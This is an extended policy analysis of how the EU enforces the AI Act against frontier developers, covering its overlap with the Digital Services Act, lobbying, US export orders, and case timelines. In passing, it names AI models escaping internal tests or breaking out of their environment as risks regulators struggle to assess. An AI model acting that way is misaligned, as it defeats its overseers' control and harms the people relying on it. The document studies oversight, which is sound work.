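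The designation closed part of a gap that Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) had pointed out in April: the Commission could use the DSA against a platform such as X that contained a chatbot, but not clearly against the chatbot itself. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service by January 2027.

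It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission based its decision on the 159.1 million people who use the search function, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but this is untested.

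"Systemic risk" has different meanings in the AI Act and the DSA. In the AI Act, it refers to risk from what the most capable models can do, while in the DSA it refers to risk from the design and use of services that reach a large part of the population, including effects on elections, public health and children. A model that helps ten people build a weapon would fall mainly under the AI Act, whereas one that gives 50 million people slightly wrong voting information would fit more naturally under the DSA.

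interface, a think tank in Berlin, has proposed a shared risk matrix for the two laws. Such a matrix would list the risks and show which law deals with each. A simple version for ChatGPT could look like this:

| Risk | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| False voting information in search answers | Covered | Only if it amounts to large-scale manipulation |
| Practical help with making a pathogen | Arguably, as a risk to public health or security | Covered |
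| News sites losing readers to ChatGPT's summaries | Covered, as a risk to media pluralism | Probably not |
| A teenager becoming dependent on the chatbot | Unclear if no search is involved | Probably not |
| An agent escaping from an internal test | Probably not | Disputed |

The matrix would show OpenAI where one assessment could serve both laws. The paper *AI Act and DSA* similarly recommends classifying risks more clearly and simplifying compliance. The matrix would also show risks that neither law clearly covers. The Next Web gives the dependent teenager as an example, and quotes Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now as saying that the AI Act guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

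Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform or search engine should be presumed to meet its duties under the Act through the DSA's risk management, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could therefore argue that its DSA assessment of election risks also satisfies the AI Act. Its argument would be much weaker for loss of control, which the DSA was not designed to address.

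The DSA's most useful contributions on frontier risk are independent audits and access for outside researchers. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. Researchers might notice that a new version answers dangerous questions more readily. But they would not see OpenAI's internal tests, and DSA cases can take years.

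The AI Omnibus also makes it difficult to use the two laws together. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA assessments and audits are the first place to look for problems, although the AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act. But according to a recital, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose a DSA audit finds that ChatGPT's search answers include usable instructions for making a toxin. If OpenAI refused permission, the AI Office could not use the audit in a case about the model and would have to obtain the evidence again under the AI Act, even though the Commission enforces both laws.

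## How much can companies and governments weaken enforcement?

Developers control most of what the AI Office learns about their models, and the American government can cut Europe off from those models or retaliate against European exports. Both developers and the American government can therefore slow a case down or make it politically harder to pursue. Companies also helped persuade the EU to delay part of the Act. But as of 6 December 2026, there was no public evidence that company or government pressure had changed a specific enforcement decision about a model.

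### Controlling the information

A developer can influence what the AI Office learns, without lying, by choosing how to test its model. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one of every 50 attempts on average. A company that makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^20), and could then truthfully report that the model failed every time. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 2%. A criminal gang that made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

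The Code's reporting rules and the AI Office's power to demand more information don't help much if the company never ran the revealing test.

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that companies' control over information slows a case down. The AI Office took nine to eleven weeks to move to formal requests, reportedly because the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. That doesn't prove either company deliberately held anything back, since internal investigations also take time.

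A case under the Digital Services Act suggests how long a weak self-assessment can last. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this finding. Weak self-assessments could last even longer under the AI Act, because millions of users see scam advertisements, while most of the AI Office's work concerns risks that outsiders cannot see.

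### Refusing the Code

The Code is voluntary, so the leading developers could have made it almost useless by all refusing to sign, but most of them signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists 26 early signatories as of 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, and Anthropic also signed.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. This partial refusal hardly matters for frontier risk, because xAI accepted the chapter that covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

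Meta refused the whole Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). His complaint about scope has some merit, since the Code requires a company to stop if a risk is unacceptable and Article 55 does not. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code still has to satisfy Article 55, with much less guidance on how to do it.

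The list has since shrunk. The European Commission now names 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on an earlier copy of the list but no longer is, while none of the large developers has left. Meta is still absent, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Meta's absence matters more than it did in 2025. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks. If Muse Wonder is in the systemic-risk category, as a frontier model almost certainly would be, Meta gets no open-source exemption even if it publishes the weights. Constantin (2026) suggests in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties depend on whether it publishes them, but that would be true only of a weaker model.

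Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice face only a small disadvantage until the AI Office opens a case. Signatories get what the European Commission calls "increased trust", and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A company's refusal to sign the Code also makes more work for the AI Office, which can compare signatories' reports against a common set of commitments but must assess every other company's methods separately. This is manageable with only one large American company refusing. If several signatories left at once, a safety team of about 40 people would struggle, so the possibility of leaving gives signatories some bargaining power. They could use it in the taskforce chaired by the AI Office, where signatories regularly discuss how to apply the Code. Nobody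 has shown that any signatory has threatened to leave.

### Keeping products out of Europe

Technology companies have repeatedly launched products late in the EU, or not at all, and blamed its laws:

| Product | What the company blamed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network (2023) | Upcoming EU rules, widely taken to mean the Digital Markets Act | It reached the EU about five months after its American launch |
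| Apple Intelligence (2024) | The Digital Markets Act | It reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images (2024) | An unpredictable regulatory environment | Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU |
| Siri AI, Apple's new assistant (2026) | The Digital Markets Act | It was still missing from European iPhones in October 2026 |

The Digital Markets Act is the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which must give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to open users' data to any virtual assistant without proper protection, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to phase in a solution over 18 months. Regnier, speaking for the Commission, replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and called EU law "non-negotiable", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame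 each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple was trying to put pressure on Brussels. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (Van Genabith, 2026) reports his view that a further delay of about five months would be the best case. Gurman is an experienced reporter, but he is inferring Apple's motives, and Apple's own explanation could also be partly true. In June, at least, the tactic did not win Apple the exemption.

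None of these disputes was about the Act's rules for frontier models. The closest case is OpenAI's threat in May 2023, when Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU later adopted binding rules for models, and OpenAI stayed and signed the Code.

Apple can wait because Europeans still buy iPhones without the new Siri. A company whose main product is the model itself is in a weaker position. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose almost €1.7 billion in sales by staying out for five months, nearly three times its maximum fine of €600 million. It would stay out only if it hoped to change the rules permanently, or if compliance was extremely expensive.

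A developer could more plausibly threaten to withhold a single powerful feature than to leave the European market, and doing so would cost it less. It could sell its ordinary chatbot in Europe but withhold its best cybersecurity model. European companies would then complain to the Commission that their competitors had better defences.

### Going to court

No dispute over the model rules appears to have reached the EU courts, which is unsurprising because the Commission has not yet made a decision that would hurt a developer enough to justify a challenge.

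Any large fine will probably end up in court. For the developer in the example, spending €20 million on lawyers to fight a €600 million fine would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of annulment by just over three percentage points. A lawsuit would not normally suspend a restriction on a model, so the prospect of litigation matters mainly before the Commission reaches a decision. If the Commission expects every decision to end in court, it will choose narrow cases and prepare them slowly.

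The Commission has reason to be careful about its jurisdiction. In 2021 it relied on a new reading of the merger rules to examine the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes cancer tests. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had no power to review the deal, and the Commission had to withdraw its decisions, including a €432 million fine. A case about a model that OpenAI never released would carry a similar risk.

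The Commission does act against large companies where its powers are clear. In a competition case, it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while it investigates. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's technical arguments.

The prospect of a long court case can also push both sides to settle. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Meta ended one Digital Services Act case by promising users a simpler way to report illegal content. Such a settlement can be a good result, since the company changes its conduct years before a court would have ruled. But the Commission might accept a weak promise to avoid going to court. In a frontier AI case, outsiders would find it hard to tell a weak promise from a strong one,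 because the promise might concern the design of confidential tests.

### Lobbying

Businesses planned to spend at least €381.7 million on lobbying the EU institutions in 2026, up 7.8% on 2025, according to a June 2026 report summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips*. The total covers every industry, with digital companies among the biggest spenders. The report is by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence but take their figures from what companies declare in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025 the same groups had put the digital industry's spending at €151 million a year.

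The *Financial Times* counted 302 meetings between Google and EU decision-makers since the 2024 European election, or about five every two weeks, along with 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon (Andersen, 2026, *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*). It compared the register with records from the Parliament and the Commission to get these figures. Each of the three had more meetings than any single European company, and American technology companies also spent more on lobbying (Kitson, 2026, *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*).

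These figures measure access on all subjects combined, so a meeting about app stores counts the same as one about model evaluations. They also provide little information about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the AI Office's current work.

Lobbying could influence enforcement decisions because the Commission, which formally takes them, also negotiates trade deals and drafts the laws that companies want changed. A developer that cannot persuade the AI Office's engineers can therefore try to persuade a commissioner responsible for trade or industry. National data protection authorities, by contrast, are legally independent of their governments.

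Companies can also work through national governments. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), an investigation for LobbyControl with Corporate Europe Observatory, describes a large lobbying campaign to weaken EU data protection law with support from Germany and Ireland. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies and, when the investigation appeared, held the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws.

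### From calls for a pause to the AI Omnibus

The political case for weakening the Act rests on competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because it had too many rules and they were too complicated. The Commission made "simplification" a priority, and companies applied the argument to AI.

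In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models by two years. The duties for general-purpose models were due to begin within weeks. Within days, the Commission publicly ruled out any pause.

Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. In the meantime, Draghi had called for a pause in those rules, and the French and German governments had asked for a 12-month delay. The *Financial Times* reported that technology companies and the American government had also pressed for changes. The resulting AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left the model developers' duties in place.

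Lobbying probably had some influence on the delay, since companies publicly asked for one and got much of what they wanted. But standards and national authorities were both late, so the Commission might have proposed some delay even if no company had asked. The most prominent request came from European industry, so the delay can't be described simply as American companies defeating European regulators.

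Civil society groups opposed the postponement but failed to stop it. More than 133 organisations and experts urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* later complained that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament all supported changes that would weaken core safeguards.

### Why the rules for models survived

One explanation is that the model rules had determined defenders. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding duties for the largest models with codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules and largely got them. When a draft of the Code seemed too weak in March 2025, Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had led the talks on the Act for the Parliament and the Council, joined other negotiators in asking Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not protect society against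 systemic risks.

But many of the same defenders also opposed weakening the high-risk rules, and lost. Having defenders was clearly not enough.

Another explanation is that nobody fought hard against the model rules because nobody had yet suffered from them. When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, it could not fine a model provider, and the AI Office was treating signatories leniently. This cannot be the full explanation either, because companies fiercely fought the high-risk rules before those rules had even begun to apply.

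The main difference was probably who would bear the cost and how well they could predict it. The high-risk rules would affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and software firms, which still had no standards to follow. The strictest model rules affected perhaps a dozen developers, mostly American, and most had signed the Code, which already set out how to comply. A European politician could help local employers by delaying the high-risk rules, but would have gained little by delaying the model rules.

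On this view, the defenders made the model rules hard to attack, and fewer people wanted to attack them because they were not being enforced. Enforcement will create opposition that the rules have not yet faced. If the Commission fines OpenAI or restricts a model that thousands of European firms use, both the developer and its customers will have a reason to demand new amendments.

### Pressure from Washington

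The American government opposed parts of the EU's system before it took effect. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code, and it criticised the final version that summer. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In December the US trade representative named European firms that could face retaliation, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify.

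These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the rules for platforms, but a fine under the AI Act could easily provoke the same response. The EU exports more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so one extra percentage point of tariffs would amount to about €5 billion a year, more than eight times the maximum fine for the developer in the example. American importers would bear part of the cost, and the US president might not carry out the threat, but a Commission president would still have to consider it.

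EU governments are also discussing a digital tax that would fall mainly on large American companies, according to The News International. This gives each side something else to bargain with, so AI Act enforcement could more easily become part of a wider deal.

Washington also opposes international rules, arguing that they would hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Uuk reports that the EU has nonetheless backed a plan for a global organisation that would keep watch on AI safety. Finland and Norway are leading the effort, and another 20 countries have signed the proposal. American opposition does not prevent the AI Office from enforcing the Act, but it leaves Europe acting largely alone against companies based elsewhere and makes it easier to portray each case as an attack on the United States.

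The American government used its most direct form of control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-American staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also cut off ENISA. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version.

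The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the EU then had to negotiate with the White House as well as the developer. By 10 September, 90 days after the order, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Regnier attributed this to constructive engagement with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic's cooperation would have achieved little while the US government forbade access.

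The EU's new powers may not secure access for its evaluators if a company's own government forbids it. A fine for refusing access requires intent or negligence, and a company that obeyed a binding order would say it had no choice. A US order barring foreign nationals would exclude most of the Commission's evaluators.

The June order is the clearest evidence that a government can interrupt European scrutiny of a frontier model. The United States cited national security, and nothing suggests it meant to obstruct the AI Act, but a future administration could use the same power to do so.

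### What the midterm elections may change

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement. According to the *Financial Times*, as summarised by Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss AI governance with the new Congress but warned that it would take time.

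The result of the US midterm elections may matter less for enforcement than EU officials hope. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and the president will still have wide authority over tariffs and export controls. Congress could pass laws to limit that authority, but it would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Many Democrats may also dislike large European fines on American companies, even if they want stricter rules at home.

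A US federal law with similar duties would help more. A developer that already had to test its models and report incidents in the United States would spend less to comply in Europe, and would have little basis for calling the EU's requirements unreasonable. Such a law is possible, but the EU cannot count on it when planning enforcement.

### What pushes the other way

The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy by world standards, and no large developer wants to lose them as customers. This is the main reason to expect companies to stay in the EU market even if they argue with the Commission. The market is a weaker restraint on developers that earn little in Europe, including some of the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

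Business customers may also favour compliance. From December 2027, a bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on someone else's model will need reliable documentation to meet its own duties. Companies such as IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER, which sell mainly to businesses, signed the Code and probably saw some commercial value in it. But customers want a product that works and keeps them out of legal trouble, so they have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

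The export order gave European politicians a different reason to want control over AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes calls for AI "sovereignty" from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right. This could strengthen the AI Office, because a government that worries about depending on American models has reason to want them inspected. It could also weaken the Act, because the obvious way to reduce that dependence is to help European developers grow, and they will ask for lighter rules.

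The break-ins of summer 2026 made it harder to argue that frontier risks were imaginary. In November, three non-profit groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, addressed an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the member states' governments. According to Uuk, the letter argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that systemic risk had shifted sharply during the year.

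The signatories asked the EU for full enforcement of the Act, independent checks on developers' claims, and support for a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada had proposed. They also argued that these measures would benefit European companies. This is a shrewd reply to the competitiveness argument and has some merit, because the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign developers, while European firms depend on the models being safe.

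The European Council does not decide individual cases, so the letter cannot directly speed up an investigation. But national leaders can help provide the money and political support that the AI Office needs more than new powers, because they negotiate the EU's long-term budget and can tell the Commission they will support it if Washington retaliates.

### Has pressure changed an enforcement decision?

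The best-documented case of political interference comes from competition law. In early September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology, but the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected and the Commission held back the announcement. The European Union was then waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. A few days later, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion anyway. Trade policy seems to have delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

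The Commission also issued its preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, despite more than a year of American threats. This suggests that it is still willing to act against American companies. It could still be making smaller concessions, such as lowering a fine or not opening a case, which would leave little public trace.

In the AI Act's first four months, the choice that looked most suspicious was the Commission's apparent decision not to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests in August. The Commission said it was already in close contact with some developers. That explanation is plausible, and no document or witness has contradicted it. The planned proceedings against the two companies may slip from December to January. A month's delay would be normal in a first case under a new law, and would suggest interference only if an internal record or an official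 linked it to a trade negotiation or a company's request.

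## How quickly has the EU enforced its other digital laws?

The EU has usually taken one to three years to fine a large technology company after opening a case against it. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and worked at the pace of its recent platform cases, it would reach a decision between February 2028 and May 2029. Companies have sometimes changed their products much sooner, mainly when a regulator stopped a product or threatened to.

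The EU's record comes from three laws. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) against companies such as Apple and Google. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The case is usually led by the authority in the country where the company has its EU headquarters, which for many American companies is Ireland.

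### Nine completed cases

The DSA dates below come from the European Commission's case list. The last column compares each fine with the legal maximum: 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA, 10% under the DMA and 4% under the GDPR. These comparisons are estimates based on the whole corporate group's reported turnover.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Months | Fine | Share of maximum |
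|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 24 | €120 million | Unknown |
| DSA: Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 19 | €200 million | About 6% |
| DSA: AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | €550 million | About 7% |
| DMA: Apple | 25 March 2024 | 24 June 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €500 million | About 1% |
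| DMA: Meta | 25 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €200 million | About 1% |
| DMA: Google | 25 March 2024 | 19 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €460 million and €430 million | About 1% each |
| GDPR: WhatsApp | December 2018 | December 2020 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million | About 7% |
| GDPR: Meta's data transfers | August 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion | About 27% |
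| GDPR: ChatGPT, in Italy | March 2023 | January 2024 | December 2024 | 21 | €15 million | About 25% |

In the WhatsApp case and the Meta data-transfer case, the "preliminary findings" are the draft decisions that the Irish authority sent to its counterparts in other countries. Those authorities objected and a European board had to settle the disputes, which is partly why these cases took the longest.

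Completed cases make the Commission look faster than it is, because the slowest ones are still open. It opened its DSA case against Meta in April 2024, and 31 months later it had only just reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements. Its decision against X settled only the simpler part of the X case: the misleading blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. That case also covered illegal content and disinformation, and the Commission's list showed no decision on those by November 2026.

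The DMA sets a 12-month target for deciding non-compliance cases. The Commission missed it by a month for Apple and Meta and by 16 months for Google. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, reports possible reasons for the Google delay. The competition commissioner called the cases complicated, and regulators reportedly gave Google extra time to propose solutions. Earlier reports attributed the delay to fear of American retaliation, which EU officials denied.

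### Where the time goes

In five of the six Commission cases, more time passed after the preliminary findings than before them. The second stage took between 10 and 17 months. An AI company will have at least 21 days to answer such findings, but that minimum is a poor guide to how long the stage will last. The company reads the file, replies at length and often starts to negotiate, and the Commission has to assess each new offer.

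Enforcement also continues after a fine. X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026, almost 31 months after it opened the case.

Temu's case is a closer parallel to the AI Act because it concerned a poor risk assessment. The Commission accepted Temu's plan in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, so the assessment is due in February 2027, 28 months after the case began. The Commission reached only preliminary findings in November 2026 on the separate question of whether Temu has done enough to reduce the risk.

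Court cases add years. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando as a very large platform in April 2023. Zalando lost its challenge in September 2025, and its appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary of the law and its cases. Zalando had to follow the rules in the meantime. Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it about six months later.

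A company can also go to court before the regulator reaches a decision. Meta did this in Ireland over its data transfers, which halted the inquiry for about eight months until Meta lost.

### What the companies changed

| Case | Court challenge to the decision | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Plan accepted in July 2026 |
| Temu | Unclear | Plan accepted in October 2026; new risk assessment still to come |
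| AliExpress | Announced | Binding commitments on other issues in June 2025; plan on the fined breaches due in October 2026 |
| Apple | Yes | New App Store terms in June 2025 |
| Meta (DMA) | Yes | A choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026 |
| Google | Under consideration in July 2026 | New search layouts and app store fees, begun before the decision |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Rewritten privacy policy in late 2021 |
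| Meta's data transfers | Yes | Little: a new EU-US arrangement soon made the transfers lawful again |
| ChatGPT | Yes | New privacy information and age checks within a month, in 2023 |

Most of the companies changed something, but the fine was often not the main cause. Google had already begun testing its new search layouts when the Commission fined it. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes some of these layouts as "substantial progress towards compliance". Google was presumably responding to the investigation and the prospect of a fine. In the data transfer case, the law changed to allow the company's conduct.

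The fines have been small compared with what the laws allow. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum is €600 million. If the Commission imposed 1% to 7% of that, as it did in the DSA and DMA cases where an estimate is possible, the fine would be €6 million to €42 million, or less than four days of the developer's EU sales. A quarter of the maximum, as in two of the GDPR cases, would be €150 million, or about two weeks of EU sales.

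X may be an exception, because it is privately held and its turnover is uncertain. If its turnover was €3 billion, the fine was two-thirds of the maximum.

Critics have questioned whether the EU's fines deter companies. In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi doubted that the "low fines" on Apple and Meta would change their behaviour. Johannes Reck, the head of the travel company GetYourGuide, called for recurring fines "that make compliance the better deal" in a statement quoted by Kirkwood. The Commission can impose recurring fines under the DSA and the DMA, but it is unclear whether it can do so for AI models.

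### How far AI moves during a case

In November 2026 the research group METR reported that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks are largely in software. If the trend holds for the whole of a case lasting m months, the horizon grows by a factor of:

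2^(m / 3.6)

| Length of case | Example | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Apple | 3.6 | 12-fold |
| 19 months | Temu | 5.3 | 39-fold |
| 24 months | X | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| 28 months | Google | 7.8 | About 220-fold |

The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours when METR reported. Twelve-fold growth would bring that to about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work. After 24 months it would be about 2,700 hours, roughly a year and a half of work.

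This growth estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the trend holds. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models can finish was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow only 11-fold during a 24-month case. A model that can finish tasks 100 times as long also does not pose 100 times the risk, since the danger depends on safeguards and on what people use the model for as well. But even on the slower trend, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the Commission ruled on it.

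How much delay matters depends on what the decision is about. An order to withdraw a 2026 model would achieve little in 2028. A ruling that a company's testing method was inadequate could still be useful, because the company would have to change how it tested later models. In May 2026, for example, the Commission found fault with Temu's 2024 risk assessment, and Temu now has to assess its current service properly. But an AI developer might have released several models using the faulty method before the ruling.

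### Would a case under the AI Act be faster?

The AI Act has few companies to supervise and a single enforcer, so disagreements between national authorities can't delay a decision. This should make enforcement faster than under the GDPR, but it gives little reason to expect faster enforcement than under the DSA or the DMA. The Commission is also the sole enforcer of the DSA's systemic-risk duties for the largest platforms, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains, and the DMA covers only a handful of companies, yet cases under these two laws took 13 to 28 months.

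A more substantial advantage of the AI Act is that the Commission itself can restrict a model or take it off the market. Under the DSA, banning a platform requires a court's involvement and, according to Peers, essentially a refusal to remove illegal content. The Commission's power over models could protect people sooner, but it wouldn't speed up fines.

The main reason to expect slower cases under the AI Act is that nobody has yet established what its central duties mean in practice. Two Google cases show how much this can matter. In 2010 the Commission opened a competition case over whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results, and it took seven years to fine the company. By 2024 the EU had written a ban on such favouritism into the DMA, and a case about similar conduct took 28 months. The first AI Act case over a failure to assess the risk of a model escaping may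 be more like the 2010 case.

The AI Office has one useful precedent. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains why the company's risk assessment was inadequate. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had badly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. It had also failed to examine how its recommendations could spread these goods. An AI developer could make each of these mistakes, for example by citing published research on language models in general instead of testing its own model.

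Proof would be harder to get in a case about an AI model, however. An independent organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission and found that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. There is broad agreement on what makes a charger unsafe, but not on how to test whether a model would break out of its environment, so a developer could have its own experts dispute the method as well as the result.

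A simple case, such as one about a missing report or an unanswered request, could therefore be as quick as the Apple and Meta cases. A case about the quality of a risk assessment would probably take at least as long as the Temu case, which took 19 months. The reported case against OpenAI and Anthropic seems to be of the second kind and to also involve a dispute over the Act's scope.

A legal deadline might speed up enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android's features and share search data. The DMA allows six months for this, and the Commission issued its binding instructions on 16 July, just within the limit (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The 12-month limit for finding a breach has been much less effective, perhaps because it is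 only a target. The Commission has no deadline of either kind for AI models.

### Quick results without a final decision

The Commission got its fastest result under the DSA by threatening to impose an interim measure. In spring 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. On 22 April the Commission opened a case and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later, and on 5 August the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw it permanently legally binding. The case took 105 days, about the time one doubling takes on METR's trend.

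Italy's ChatGPT case began similarly. At the end of March 2023, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The authority did not fine OpenAI until 20 months after the service returned.

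In both cases the regulator could name a specific product, and the company could switch it off at once. The same would be true of a newly released model or a feature that lets a model act on outside networks, but much less true of a company's whole approach to testing.

Settlements aren't reliably quick. AliExpress gave binding commitments 15 months after the Commission opened the case, and TikTok took 21 months to settle a separate dispute about its advertising archive. Meta's commitments, described in Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026), came after 31 months. TikTok settled its archive case on the same day the Commission fined X, whose archive was also deficient. Cooperation spared TikTok a fine, but its case was only about two months shorter than X's.

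For any one frontier model, interim steps and informal changes will probably matter more than the final decision, because they can come while people still use the model. But they depend on the company believing that the regulator would otherwise act, and a regulator that never reached a final decision would gradually lose credibility. Unlike private promises, final decisions also settle what the law requires of the next model.

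With an AI model, the Commission would have to threaten an interim measure, and if necessary impose it, before opening formal proceedings. It could not open the case and threaten the measure on the same day, as it did with TikTok Lite.

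## How could one tell whether the oversight reduces risk?

Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether the EU's oversight has made frontier AI safer, and the Commission may not know either. One would have to compare the harm that happens with the harm that would have happened without the AI Office, and nobody can observe the second. Indirect measures are the best available substitute, but most of them need information that the Commission has not published.

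People who discuss enforcement often confuse regulatory activity, changed conduct and reduced risk. Activity is what the regulator does, such as sending a request for information. Changed conduct is what a company does differently, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release. Reduced risk means fewer or less severe incidents than there would otherwise have been.

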